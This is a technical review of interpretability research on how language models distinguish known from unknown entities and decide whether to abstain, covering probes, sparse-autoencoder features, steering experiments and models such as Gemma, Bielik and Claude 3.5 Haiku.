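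A repeat of the published steering on 400 questions raised abstention from 33% to 79%. Counting typical abstention phrases, as Ferrando and colleagues did, would have given 92% instead of 79%. The lower figure comes from a language-model judge that didn't count a response as an abstention if it also gave an answer. The effect is large by either method, but the figure of "almost 100%" depends partly on how abstentions are counted.

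Then Che and Li changed the feature only at the last token of the name, using 400 new questions. Raising it to 15.5, near the top of its normal range, moved abstention from 37% to 38.5%, a change that could easily be chance. Raising it to 118 moved abstention to 49%. They also swapped each feature's natural values between matched questions about known and unknown entities. Giving a known entity an unknown entity's value for the unknown-entity feature reproduced only 12% of the usual difference in abstention, and the corresponding swap for the known-entity feature reproduced 5%. With 148 pairs, these estimates are imprecise. The first could be as high as 34%, and neither is clearly different from zero.

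Another of their tests compares questions that use a common or a rare name for the same thing, such as the video game *Battlefield Play4Free* and its abbreviation, BFP4F. Across 500 such pairs, using the common name raised accuracy by 11.2 percentage points. Copying the whole hidden state from the common name to the rare one recovered nearly all of this gain, but copying only the known-entity feature recovered none of it. Most of what helps the model answer about a familiar name therefore lies outside this feature.

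The broader distinction between known and unknown is better supported. Che and Li computed the average difference between hidden states for known and unknown entities, then used it as a direction in place of a single feature. In Llama 3.1 8B, the model abstained on 30% of questions about known entities and 75% of questions about unknown ones. Setting the hidden states for known entities to the values that unknown entities naturally have along this direction raised abstention on known entities to 70%. A change no larger than the natural difference was therefore almost enough to reproduce the abstention rate for unknown entities.

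However, the reverse change, giving unknown entities the values of known ones, only lowered their abstention from 75% to 72%. Gemma showed the opposite pattern, as removing the signal had a substantial effect and installing it had a smaller one. Other parts of the hidden state may carry the same information, so changing it in one place may not be enough. This would also help reconcile these results with the weight-editing experiment, which blocked the unknown-entity direction at every layer and token, whereas Che and Li changed one layer at one token.

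The evidence supports a distinction between known and unknown entities that holds across subjects and can change whether a model answers. It doesn't support the idea that a single feature acts as the model's on/off switch, and it doesn't cover entities the model knows only partly.

### Other models and languages

Later studies have mostly confirmed that models separate known from unknown entities, but results for steering are more mixed. In *Where Confabulation Lives* (2025), Ardoin, Cai and Wunder built a dataset of prompts that lead models to invent facts about unknown entities. They found directions associated with this behaviour and could modify it by steering, with little other disruption.

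*Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration* (Vicentino, 2026) repeated the search on Qwen3.6-27B, a much larger model trained for reasoning. The best feature had an AUROC of 0.81, and simple probes did about as well. The signal again peaked in the middle layers. The replication used a different type of autoencoder, but this type also has a built-in cutoff, because it keeps only a fixed number of the most active features and sets the rest to zero.

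Steering with a single feature didn't improve the Qwen model's decisions about when to abstain. Switching off 200 features at once made its answers about known entities worse. Wrong answers rose from 62% to 77%, and correct ones fell from 8% to none. The features evidently affect the model's answers, but Vicentino found no setting that made it abstain more appropriately.

The separation also appears in other languages. In Polish, Brzezinka found that Bielik models separate famous from invented names almost perfectly. *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private* (2026) probed for known and unknown facts, rather than entities, in Arabic and English. The probes worked best between 50% and 69% of the way through the layers, and popularity alone did little better than chance, with an AUROC of at most 0.60. It compared only clearly known facts with clearly unknown ones and left weakly known facts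 to future work. Of the two, only Brzezinka tested intermediate cases, using real Polish names at ten levels of popularity, and found a graded signal in the models adapted to Polish.

*Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues, 2026) reports the most switch-like feature, found in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B. It was active on 88% of questions about invented things, such as the capital of "Norlandia", and on none of the questions about real ones. Yet amplifying it up to 50 times did not change how often the model abstained. One possible reason is that the feature is in layer 22, after the two heads that fetch attributes in layers 18 and 20. A feature there could detect that a name is unknown but act too late to stop those heads from fetching attributes.

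Part of this clean separation may also come from the invented names themselves, since a made-up word like "Norlandia" is an easier test than a name built from ordinary words, like "Turquoise Submarine". The length of the vector that represents the name's token before the first layer was enough to classify 83% of the questions correctly. The model has done no processing at that point, so the length can only reflect the token itself.

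Galeone and colleagues call the signal "graded, not binary", despite finding such a switch-like feature. They base this on a single attention head in layer 9, whose output separates invented entities from real ones perfectly and obscure real entities from common ones with an AUROC of 0.993. A single on-off score couldn't make both distinctions, because it would have to group obscure entities with either the invented ones or the common ones. But a head's output consists of many numbers, and a classifier fitted separately to each comparison could rely on different ones. The result would be clearer evidence against the binary view if a single score placed invented, obscure and common entities in order.

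## The case for a graded signal

In 2024, Gottesman and Geva built KEEN (Knowledge Estimation of Entities), a probe whose single score ranks entities by how much a model knows about them. It uses the hidden states for a name to predict what share of questions about that entity the model will answer correctly. Brzezinka's experiment with ten levels of popularity tests the graded view more directly.

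Both favour a graded signal, but neither rules out a switch.

### Predicting accuracy from a name

Most probes of familiarity learn from yes-or-no labels, but KEEN learns from fractions. Gottesman and Geva took 3,472 entities from PopQA, an English question set, and asked each model an average of 5.3 questions per entity, such as where a person was born. The share of correct answers, $y$, became the entity's label. They then gave the model the words "This document describes" followed by the name, and took the hidden states of the name's last token from three neighbouring layers, about three quarters of the way up. After rescaling the numbers to lie between 0 and 1, they averaged the three layers to get $z$. Training chooses the weights $\theta$ that minimise

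$$\left(y - \sigma(\theta \cdot z)\right)^2$$

across the training entities. On entities that the probe had not seen, its predictions correlated with the model's actual accuracy at 0.58 to 0.68 in six models. Wikipedia page views managed only 0.25 to 0.32.

That comparison probably exaggerates KEEN's advantage over popularity, because page views are extremely uneven and a few huge counts can distort an ordinary correlation. Gottesman and Geva also tried to predict the share of true claims in biographies that the models wrote. For Vicuna 13B, putting page views on a logarithmic scale raised their correlation with that share from below 0.4 to 0.65, almost level with KEEN's 0.66. KEEN still did better than popularity in every case.

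KEEN's score also falls as a model hedges on a larger share of the questions about an entity, although KEEN was not trained to predict hedging. Gottesman and Geva trained Llama 2 7B further on Wikipedia paragraphs about one entity, and repeated this for 20 entities. On average, accuracy on the chosen entity rose by 0.16 and its KEEN score by 0.18. A graded signal should rise with extra learning, but the average could also rise because a few of the 20 entities switched from unknown to known.

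The same training made the model worse at answering questions about some other entities. For 85 of these, accuracy fell from 0.50 to 0.24, while the KEEN score stayed about the same. Copying the name's hidden states from a middle layer to the second-last layer, which skips the layers between, recovered nearly all of the lost accuracy. KEEN therefore seems to measure what the hidden states contain, even when the later layers fail to use it.

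A correlation of 0.68 between KEEN's predictions and accuracy is not enough to show that the signal is graded, because a binary signal could produce a higher one. If accuracy were spread evenly between 0 and 1, a signal that switched on at exactly 0.5 would correlate with accuracy at 0.87. The roughly linear rise of KEEN's predictions with accuracy is not enough either, because the predictions would rise this way on average if a binary signal were just more likely to be on for better-known entities.

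A probe with thousands of weights can also add up many separate cues. One version of KEEN uses the words that the hidden states promote as its input, and gives positive weight to words such as "Senator", "Players" and "Movie". In Pythia 12B, football clubs whose hidden states strongly promote "Players" have accuracies of 0.60 to 0.75, compared with an average of 0.35 for all entities. Some of KEEN's success may therefore come from recognising kinds of entity on which the model is more accurate. Even if every cue were binary, their sum would be graded. KEEN is good evidence that the hidden states contain information about how much a model knows, but the model itself may never combine that information into one quantity.

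### Ten levels of popularity

Brzezinka included moderately popular entities, which Ferrando and colleagues had left out. The dataset has 1,200 real entities and 240 invented ones, split evenly among Polish athletes, writers, musicians and cities. Each group has 30 real entities from each of ten bands of Polish Wikipedia page views, and its invented names match the real ones in token count.

The twelve models come from the Bielik, PLLuM, Gemma-4 and Qwen3 families. PLLuM's developers continued training existing models on Polish text. Gemma-4, from Google, and Qwen3, from Alibaba, are multilingual models without a Polish focus. Brzezinka asked each model in one Polish sentence who or what the entity is, and read the model's activity at the last token of the question, before it began to answer.

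Brzezinka measured familiarity in two ways. The first was a probe trained to distinguish real names in the top three popularity bands from invented ones, and it scored only names it had not been trained on. The second was dispersion, which describes whether activity in an MLP layer is spread over many units or concentrated in a few. Dispersion has no fitted weights, but Brzezinka chose the layer and formula that best separated the most popular band from the invented names.

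The table gives the rank correlation between each measure and page views among real entities, averaged over the four groups.

| Model | Polish-adapted | Probe | Dispersion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bielik 1.5B | yes | 0.35 | 0.37 |
| Bielik 4.5B | yes | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| Bielik Minitron-7B | yes | 0.44 | 0.41 |
| Bielik 11B | yes | 0.57 | 0.38 |
| PLLuM 4B | yes | 0.29 | 0.00 |
| PLLuM 8B | yes | 0.36 | 0.28 |
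| PLLuM 12B | yes | 0.28 | 0.27 |
| Gemma-4 E4B | no | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| Gemma-4 12B | no | 0.09 | 0.19 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | no | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| Qwen3 4B | no | −0.01 | 0.16 |
| Qwen3 14B | no | 0.11 | 0.13 |

Every Polish-adapted model scores between 0.28 and 0.57 on the probe, and no other model exceeds 0.11. Dispersion separates the two groups less clearly. In Bielik 11B, the average probe score rises with popularity across the whole range. In Gemma-4 12B and Qwen3 14B, it rises from invented to real names and then stays almost level as popularity increases.

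A correlation of 0.57 sounds like clear evidence of gradation, but a switch can produce it too. Suppose that a signal is on for the most popular share $q$ of the real names and off for the rest, and that noise orders the names at random within each group. The rank correlation with popularity is then

$$\rho = 3q(1-q)$$

With $q = 0.25$, this gives 0.56, practically the figure for Bielik 11B. With $q = 0.5$, it gives 0.75.

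This second value matches the average correlation of 0.75 in Brzezinka's pilot study, which concluded that familiarity is graded. Half of the pilot's 336 real entities were famous and half obscure, so a signal that only separated those two groups would also score exactly 0.75. Brzezinka adds that the correlation held among the famous names alone, which is much harder to explain with a binary signal, but gives no figure for it.

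The shape of the curve is better evidence than the coefficient. If the signal switched on at a fixed level of page views, the curve would stay flat up to that level and then jump, but Bielik 11B's curve rises throughout. The signal could still be binary, because Brzezinka's curves show averages over bands of page views, which could make a sudden switch look gradual. A plot of individual scores in the middle bands would be more informative.

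A graded signal seems more likely to me than a binary signal blurred in just the right way to look graded, but I base this more on the shape of one family's curves than on the correlations.

Bielik 11B's accuracy also rises with an entity's popularity. Brzezinka sampled five answers for each of 240 real entities and had Claude Opus 4.8 judge whether they were correct. The share of correct answers rose from 0.06 in the least popular band to 0.68 in the most popular. A second judge, GPT-5.2, agreed with Claude on about 90% of a sample of answers from all the models and found nearly the same trend for Bielik. Popularity could be driving both the score and the accuracy, but Brzezinka finds that familiarity still helps predict errors after controlling for popularity.

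### The effect of training on Polish

Bielik and Qwen3 differ in many ways besides the amount of Polish in their training data, so Brzezinka also compared two PLLuM models with the models they were built from. Each pair shares an architecture, a tokeniser and a size. The probe correlation rises from 0.10 in Mistral-NeMo 12B to 0.28 in its Polish-adapted version, PLLuM 12B, and from 0.19 in Llama 3.1 8B to 0.36 in PLLuM 8B. PLLuM's developers also trained their models to follow instructions, which may account for some of the change, but the additional Polish training data is the obvious explanation.

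Model size matters much less. Qwen3 14B has eight times as many parameters as Qwen3 1.7B, but its correlation is only 0.04 higher. Within the Bielik family, the probe's correlation grows with size, but the correlation for dispersion does not.

The language of the question hardly matters. Using an earlier set of names, Brzezinka replaced the Polish question with "Who is" and left the name unchanged. Probes trained on one language kept at least 96% of their AUROC in the other when separating famous from invented names. English questions didn't improve the signal in Gemma-4, so its difficulty seems to come from the Polish entities rather than Polish grammar. When the test also used entities that were new to the probe, Bielik's probes kept 98% to 100%, but Gemma-4's kept only 74% to 93%.

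In a statistical test across the twelve models, a gap this large between Polish-adapted and other models would arise by chance about 1 time in 800. But the test treats the models as independent, and models in the same family share much of their training. Brzezinka points out that the real sample size is closer to four families than to twelve models, which makes the two before-and-after comparisons the strongest evidence.

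### What else the probe could be reading

The probe learned to distinguish popular names from invented ones, which ties its score to popularity. It would therefore give intermediate scores to names that share only some of the popular names' characteristics. This can't be the whole explanation, because the same training produced nearly flat curves in Gemma-4 and Qwen3. But the probe may have picked up different things in different models.

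A probe trained to separate real from invented entities may rely partly on the form of the name. Brzezinka found that a classifier given only the letters of a name, and no language model activity, separates them with an AUROC of 0.786. On the same task, the probe reaches 0.934 in Bielik 11B, 0.903 in PLLuM 12B, 0.871 in Gemma-4 12B and 0.859 in Qwen3 14B, where it is only 0.07 better than the letter-based classifier. If a model's activity contains little information about familiarity, the probe will rely more on name form, and more famous entities need not have more plausible spellings.

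Differences among real names are harder to explain by the form of the name. In the earlier Bielik study, Brzezinka used dispersion to separate famous athletes from obscure real ones, with an AUROC of at least 0.97. Obscure and invented names were much harder to tell apart, with an AUROC of 0.70 to 0.82. If the scores form bell curves of equal width, the obscure athletes are on average at least 2.7 standard deviations below the famous ones, but only 0.7 to 1.3 above the invented ones.

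This counts against a signal that only registers whether a person exists, since that would group the obscure athletes with the famous ones. It is still consistent with a binary signal for whether the model knows anything useful about a person. That signal would be off for both obscure and invented names, and the form of the names could explain the small difference between the two groups.

Token frequency is another possible confound. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that a linear readout of the hidden states can recover the current token's log frequency in training with an $R^2$ of about 0.92 to 0.94 in Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and two Gemma 2 models. These models evidently encode a finely graded measure of frequency, but for the token rather than the entity. KEEN uses the hidden states at the last token of the name, and a probe there could give "Roman Kowalski"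 a higher score than "Roman Lewandowicz" because "Kowalski" is a common surname.

A model can also give an obscure name the associations of a better-known one. Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, read out what the open model OLMo 3 7B associates with various names. Its strongest association for Rolf Thommessen, listed in their data as an actor, was the first part of the word "whistleblowing", apparently because the law firm Thommessen is known for its work in that area. A graded score for such a name might partly measure how familiar the model is with someone or something else.

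### Why some curves are flat

The curves in Gemma-4 and Qwen3 could be flat for either of two reasons. The signal might be nearly binary and on for every real name, or it might be graded but vary little here because the models learned almost nothing about any of these entities.

Their answers support the second explanation. Brzezinka found that Qwen3 14B answered correctly only 16% of the time even in the most popular band. Gemma-4 12B was harder to score because it often abstained, and the judge usually counted abstentions as correct. When it answered, it was right 25% of the time in the most popular band and never in the least popular one.

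*Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private* sorts facts from Arabic Wikipedia into ten bands by local popularity and counts a fact as unknown if fewer than a quarter of the model's answers are right. When asked in Arabic, Gemma-4 12B did not know 91% of the facts in the least popular band and 82% of those in the most popular. Local popularity only weakly predicts what this model has learned, so there is little reason to expect a graded signal to follow it closely.

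The before-and-after comparison also supports a graded signal. Mistral-NeMo's curve was almost flat, and it became steeper after training on more Polish text. This fits a model that had learned little about these people and places, because more Polish text would teach it most about those mentioned most often. The curve should not have become steeper if it was flat because a switch was already on for nearly every real name.

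Neither argument is conclusive, because Gemma-4 separates real from invented names better than is possible from spelling alone. It may recognise that some of these names exist without being able to recall facts about them. Testing Gemma-4 on English entities from very obscure to very famous would help, since it should be able to recall many facts about the famous ones. A flat curve across that range would be good evidence for a binary signal.

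### Counting names in the training data

In *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026) counted mentions of 2,000 people, places, organisations, artworks and products in 7.4 trillion tokens of OLMo's published training text. For each type, they took the 200 rarest and the 200 most common entities from a larger random sample.

Page views had a rank correlation of 0.76 with the true counts overall, but only 0.10 among the rare entities. If the same holds for Polish names, the order of Brzezinka's lower bands is a poor guide to how often each name appeared in the models' training data. Even a perfectly graded signal would then correlate more weakly with page views than with actual exposure.

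Mozafari and colleagues also asked two OLMo models which of two entities was more popular, and turned the answers into a ranking. The ranking correlated with the training counts at 0.74 for the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.80 for the 32-billion one. Since half of the entities were rare and half common, a binary signal could again reach 0.75. But the larger model's ranking also correlated with the counts within each half, at 0.51 among common entities and 0.31 among rare ones, so the model could to some extent order entities that a binary signal would treat as equal.

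This is a graded result in English, from a model more than twice the size of any that Brzezinka tested, but it concerns the models' answers, not their hidden states. A model might judge popularity from facts it recalls, such as a person's Olympic medal, without any separate sense of how familiar the name is.

*Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) finds a related pattern in models that compare two entities. Early in training, they tend to choose the one they have seen more often, and the logarithm of the ratio between the two counts helps predict the choice. A binary signal would not explain a preference between two known entities, because it would be the same for both.

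Researchers have also looked for the effect of training frequency inside models. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, studied relations such as the one between musicians and their instruments. To get from "Miles Davis" to "trumpet", a model passes the hidden state $s$ for the name through many layers. They tested how well a single linear formula,

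$$o \approx Ws + b$$

could stand in for those layers, where $o$ is the hidden state that produces the answer. Their main measure was how often they could use the formula to edit the hidden state for a name and make the model give a chosen different answer, such as "guitar".

Across 25 relations, this measure correlated at 0.82 with how often the names and answers occurred together in training, and at 0.66 with how often the names occurred at all. The measure exceeded 0.9 on average once names and answers had occurred together about 1,000 times in OLMo 7B, 2,000 times in GPT-J and 4,000 times in OLMo 1B. These counts are not evidence of thresholds in the model, because the researchers chose the 0.9 line and a smoothly rising curve would also cross it at some point.

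Brzezinka correctly cites this work as evidence that linear representations track frequency, but it supports graded familiarity only indirectly, because the formula describes a whole relation and doesn't measure how well the model knows any one musician. The link with name frequency may also be weak. In OLMo 3 7B, Rohweder and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.14 between name frequency and a different measure of how well the formula works, which could easily be chance. The correlation was 0.46 for the frequency of names and answers together. Linear structure appears to depend more on how often the model read the fact than on how often it read the name.

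The most direct test would plot each name's familiarity score against the exact number of times the name appears in the training text. *Toward a Gricean Retreat* (Srinivas, Khatwani and Pacheco, 2026) came close to this by counting how often samples of real and invented English names appeared in the Pythia models' training text. The median real name appeared between 112 and 1,989 times, depending on the relation, and the median invented name at most twice. Probes separated the two groups with an AUROC above 0.90 in models with more than 2 billion parameters. But the probes had only two labels, and the paper does not report whether their scores rose with the number of mentions. *LMEnt* (2025) provides models trained on text in which every entity mention is marked, which would make such a plot fairly easy to produce.

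### Names with a known history

Experimenters can also avoid the problem of name form by teaching a model invented names. Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025), in *Fresh in memory*, replaced the names of 16,000 famous people with random aliases and trained Llama 3.2 1B on questions and answers about them. They divided the aliases into six groups and taught the model one group after another, with five passes over each. Because the aliases were random, no group had more natural or common names than another.

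They then averaged the hidden states for each group and drew a line from aliases the model had never seen to aliases it had. The groups fell along this line in the order the model had trained on them, with the most recent furthest from the unseen aliases. Training one group for 15 passes instead of five moved it further along the line. The line that separates seen from unseen aliases therefore also reflects how recently, and how much, the model trained on them.

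An on-off signal could again produce these averages if the model had forgotten more of the older aliases. Krasheninnikov and colleagues also trained probes to distinguish the first group from the last, and these were right more than 90% of the time on aliases they had not been trained on. An on-off signal could explain this accuracy only if it had turned off for most of the first group. The researchers then trained the model for another 30 passes on all six groups mixed together, so that every group had the same recent exposure. The probes were still right about 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Forgetting is unlikely to explain this difference, since the model had just been trained on all six groups.

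The individual hidden states overlap considerably, and the models are small, with at most 8 billion parameters. The axis also follows recency more clearly than the amount of training. In ordinary training, a name that appears often has usually also appeared recently, so a graded score for famous and obscure people could reflect either the amount of training or recency. Recency would be a much weaker guide to how many facts a model can recall.

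## The case for a graded signal with a cutoff at the decision

The two-stage view requires evidence that the signal is graded, that the decision to answer or abstain is separable from the signal, and that the signal influences the decision.

Lindsey and colleagues traced the computation behind individual replies in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model released in October 2024. They trained a more readable stand-in for the model's MLPs, with 30 million features, and mapped how those features activate or inhibit one another to produce a reply. These maps describe the stand-in, so the researchers checked them by changing the same features in the original model.

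### A default that known names suppress

When Haiku runs as a plain text predictor, it completes "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with pickleball. When a user asks the chat version which sport Batkin plays, it apologises and replies that it can't find a record of him.

Features related to sports push the first word of that reply towards naming a sport, but a group of "can't answer" features pushes more strongly towards an apology. Features that are active on almost any chat prompt activate the "can't answer" group, so the model declines by default. "Unknown name" features add to the push towards an apology. They also seem to be on by default, because the name's tokens and a general feature for first names are enough to activate them.

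When the question is about Michael Jordan, features specific to him activate known-entity and "known answer" features. These inhibit the "can't answer" features, and the model replies "Basketball". Adding the "known" features to the Batkin prompt made Haiku name a seemingly random sport, such as chess. Suppressing the "known answer" features in the Jordan prompt sometimes produced uncertain replies such as "Underspecified".

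A simple switch could explain both cases. The evidence for a graded signal comes from two further prompts that ask Haiku to name a paper by a particular researcher. One asks about Josh Batson, who co-wrote the Haiku study, and the other about Andrej Karpathy, a much better-known AI researcher.

| Person | "Known" features | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| Michael Jordan | active | the right sport |
| Andrej Karpathy | several active, but more weakly than for Jordan | a famous paper he did not write |
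| Josh Batson | "known answer" features inactive | abstains |
| Michael Batkin | do not suppress the default | abstains |

Activating the "known answer" features in the Batson prompt made the model hallucinate, and stronger activation had a stronger effect. Suppressing the "known" features in the Karpathy prompt strengthened the "can't answer" features, and the model eventually abstained.

The competition between the two pathways can be written as a rough formula. Let $b$ be the default push towards abstaining, $k$ the strength of the "known" features, $w$ how strongly they inhibit the default, and $s$ the push towards some particular answer. The model abstains when

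$$b - wk > s, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad k < \frac{b - s}{w}$$

In this simplified version, Karpathy and Jordan are both above the cutoff, so the difference between them doesn't affect whether the model answers. The cutoff doesn't require a separate component, because if the model always outputs the most probable word, a small difference between the two pushes is enough to determine which reply it gives. The cutoff would also vary with the question, since $s$ is larger when a plausible guess is easy to make.

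Four prompts are weak evidence for this. The questions about Jordan and Karpathy also differ, so the weaker features may reflect the request for a paper rather than how well the model knows Karpathy. Some interventions gave unexpected results. For example, activating the "unknown name" features did not make Haiku abstain on Jordan. Lindsey and colleagues also had to change features by much more than their original activity to get interesting effects, and they conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism. Their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and the published cases are successes. The Haiku study shows that graded inhibition of a default can occur, but not how often it decides whether the model answers.

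### A dose-response experiment

Brzezinka tested a newer model, Gemma-4-12B, with many more names. The experiment used 42 well-known Polish athletes, 42 obscure ones and 42 invented ones. Subtracting the average hidden state for the obscure and invented athletes from the average for the well-known ones gave a familiarity direction $d$ at layer 30, about two thirds of the way up the model. Brzezinka then added this direction at every token position while the model processed the question and wrote its answer:

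$$x^{\text{new}} = x + \alpha \, \frac{\lVert x \rVert}{\sqrt{3840}} \, d$$

Here $d$ has length 1 and 3,840 is the number of values in a hidden state. Setting $\alpha = 8$ therefore adds a vector 13% as long as the hidden state, and $\alpha = 24$ adds one 39% as long. These vectors are much smaller than the one Ferrando and colleagues used, but they are added to more tokens.

| Athletes | Abstention with no push | Pushed towards "known" ($\alpha = 8$) | Pushed towards "unknown" ($\alpha = -24$) |
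|---|---|---|---|
| Well known | 24% | 0% | 100% |
| Obscure | 81% | 0% | not given |
| Invented | 64% | 0% | not given |

Across the obscure and invented athletes, abstention fell from 73% to zero, and the model wrote a fluent biography for each. Brzezinka repeated the most important doses with five randomly sampled answers per athlete and got almost the same result, with abstention at 98% for the well-known athletes and about 2% for the others.

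As a control, Brzezinka added three random directions of the same length. None of them produced an abstention. However, at the doses where the familiarity direction had its full effect, the random directions ruined every answer, leaving it empty, repetitive, jumbled or not in Polish. The control shows that the length of the added direction alone doesn't explain the effect, but it can't show that familiarity is the property responsible, because the well-known athletes also differ from the others in popularity, and half of the others don't exist. A direction for popularity or existence might have worked as well.

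The groups are also small. The 24% figure is 10 of 42 athletes (95% confidence interval 14% to 39%). Brzezinka computed the direction from the same athletes used to test it, which may exaggerate the effect, although a direction computed from some of the athletes separated the rest about equally well.

### Smooth curves and abrupt flips

Abstention among the well-known athletes rose steadily over the 13 doses, but the experiment can't show that the decision itself is gradual. In the main runs the model always chose the most probable token, so each athlete at each dose produced a single answer that either was or wasn't an abstention, and only the rate for the group could change smoothly.

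Suppose that athlete $i$ has familiarity $f_i$, that a dose $\alpha$ adds $r\alpha$ to it, and that the model abstains when the total is below a cutoff $c$. The model's reply for that athlete then flips at the dose

$$\alpha_i = \frac{c - f_i}{r}$$

For each athlete, the model switches abruptly from answering to abstaining, but more familiar athletes need a larger push towards "unknown". If $c = 0$ and $r = 1$, the switch happens at a dose of −4 for an athlete with a familiarity of 4 and at −15 for one with a familiarity of 15. The group's abstention rate at any dose is the share of athletes for whom the model has already switched. Because the 42 athletes vary in familiarity, the switches happen at different doses, and the abstention rate rises in steps that together look like a smooth curve.

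The rank correlation between dose and abstention rate was −0.99. A curve with a single jump could reach only about −0.87, and one with two jumps about −0.94, so the well-known athletes must have flipped at several doses. The binary view implies that these athletes are all equally familiar and should flip at about the same dose, so the result favours a graded signal. But a binary signal could give the same curve if the athletes differed in some other way, such as how easily their names suggest a plausible answer.

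The order in which athletes flip would be more informative than the curve. On the two-stage view, athletes with the lowest familiarity before any push should flip first. Brzezinka's results without steering give some support to this prediction. Gemma-4 abstained in all five sampled answers for seven of the 42 well-known athletes, and these seven tended to have low familiarity. Brzezinka's dispersion measure separated them from the other 35 with an AUROC of 0.955.

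Among the obscure and invented athletes, familiarity hardly predicted abstention, with an AUROC of about 0.6, which could be chance. A single cutoff on familiarity should have produced a clearer pattern, with the model answering about the more familiar of these athletes and abstaining on the rest. Perhaps their familiarity varies so little that noise determines which side of the cutoff they fall on. Or something other than familiarity may determine the model's reply once a name is unfamiliar enough.

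### A separate direction for abstaining

Late layers contain information that the familiarity signal lacks about which obscure and invented athletes Gemma-4 will abstain on. Probes there predicted abstention with an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98. Brzezinka therefore computed a second direction at layer 44, from the difference between unfamiliar athletes the model abstained on and those it answered about.

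The familiarity and abstention directions have a cosine of −0.14, on a scale where 1 means the same direction, 0 means at right angles, and −1 means opposite. Random pairs of directions in this model typically have cosines within about 0.016 of zero, so the slight opposition is probably real. But it is far too weak for the abstention direction to be just the familiarity direction reversed.

Pushing the model away from abstention at layer 44 reduced its abstention rate for unfamiliar athletes from 73% to 36%. The familiarity signal at layer 30 is computed earlier, so the push could not have changed it. This is the experiment's best evidence that the familiarity signal and the decision to abstain are separable.

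The opposite push raised abstention by only 5 to 7 percentage points for unfamiliar athletes, where the rate was already high, and not at all for well-known ones. If this direction controlled the cutoff, a stricter cutoff should have made the model abstain on at least some well-known athletes, starting with the least familiar. The direction seems to suppress abstention rather than set an adjustable cutoff.

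The cosine is weak evidence of whether the first direction drives the second. The layers in between can read one direction and write another, so familiarity at layer 30 could control abstention at layer 44 even with a cosine of zero. Galeone and colleagues found similar cosines, from 0.12 to 0.20, between a direction for detecting invented entities and one for abstaining in four smaller models. Yet Gemma 2 2B invented an answer about 70% of the time, while Llama 3.2 1B always abstained. They also found that such cosines don't predict whether steering will work.

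Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, found a late abstention direction in Qwen3-1.7B and pushed the hidden state along it only at the last token of the question. Pushing along one sparse-autoencoder feature had an especially sharp effect on 30 questions that the model had answered wrongly. Increasing the push from 12% to 46% of the length of a typical hidden state raised the number of replies set to begin with the usual opening of an abstention, such as "As of my knowledge cutoff", from none to all 30.

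Only about a third of the replies with this opening went on to abstain, while the rest gave an answer. Kazei got the same proportion by forcing the model to begin with those words without changing the hidden states. This late direction seems to control how the reply starts, and the words already written then influence whether the model abstains.

Pushing the other way turned most abstentions into wrong answers but left nearly all correct answers correct, so the model had mostly been abstaining on questions it couldn't answer.

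### Similar signals, different decisions

If the decision is separate from the signal, models with similar signals should be able to behave differently. Brzezinka compared the largest model from each of four families on 240 real and 80 invented entities, with five answers for each.

| Model | Abstention on real entities | Abstention on invented entities |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4 12B | 44% | 62% |
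| Bielik 11B | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3 14B | 0% | 0% |
| PLLuM 12B | 0% | 0% |

All four models have a signal that separates real from invented names, most clearly in Bielik. Yet Bielik never abstained in 1,600 answers. In Brzezinka's first study, it was the only Bielik model to decline at all, and only for two entities. It has the information it would need to abstain on Roman Lewandowicz, but its training doesn't seem to have connected that information to abstaining.

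Gemma-4's decisions also depend on the type of entity. It abstained in 64% of its answers about real writers, 58% about athletes and 52% about musicians, but only 3% about cities. Brzezinka attributes this to a policy of caution about biographies. Gemma-4 may also have learned more about Polish cities than about Polish people, or a safe description may be easier to guess for a city, since "a town in Poland" is hard to get wrong. Its abstention rate for invented cities would help distinguish these explanations, because there are no facts about those cities for it to have learned.

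Some of the caution about people may not come from a lack of knowledge. A model trained to be careful about private individuals might decline to describe an obscure musician for that reason alone. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on these mechanisms, treats this kind of reason separately from limited knowledge.

Models can also differ in whether they answer or abstain by default. Kazei tested three small models that answered 30% to 32% of questions correctly. On questions about events after the end of their training data, Llama 3.2 3B abstained on 97.5% of those it didn't answer correctly, while Qwen3-1.7B abstained on only about a third. All 147 of Qwen's abstentions were on these questions, nearly all of which mention a year. It answered every question about obscure earlier facts and got two thirds of them wrong.

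Kazei concludes that Qwen answers by default and abstains only as an exception, the reverse of Claude 3.5 Haiku. This result supports a separate decision stage, but it fits poorly with the other half of the two-stage view, because Qwen seems to abstain in response to a recent date rather than an unfamiliar subject.

Prompts can also change the decision without new training. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, told Gemma 3 27B to abstain whenever its confidence was below a threshold. With one wording, it abstained less than 5% of the time until the threshold reached 80%, and only 34% of the time above that. With a paraphrase chosen for its effect, abstention reached 100% at the strictest threshold. The paraphrase gave the model no new facts, so it presumably changed how the model applied the rule.

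Even offering an option to abstain can affect a model's answer. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) replaced the answer option "Unknown" with irrelevant words such as "Triangular". The models chose the irrelevant word almost as often as they had chosen "Unknown", within 6.2 percentage points. At least some apparent abstention in multiple-choice tests therefore has little to do with what the model knows.

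### A soft cutoff

Kumaran and colleagues also fitted the two-stage account directly to behaviour, using confidence in an answer instead of familiarity with a name. They gave GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, 1,000 multiple-choice questions and recorded the probability it assigned to its chosen answer, after adjusting the probabilities to match its accuracy. Then they asked the same questions again with an option to abstain, and modelled the choice as

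$$P(\text{abstain}) = \sigma\left(\frac{T - C}{\tau}\right)$$

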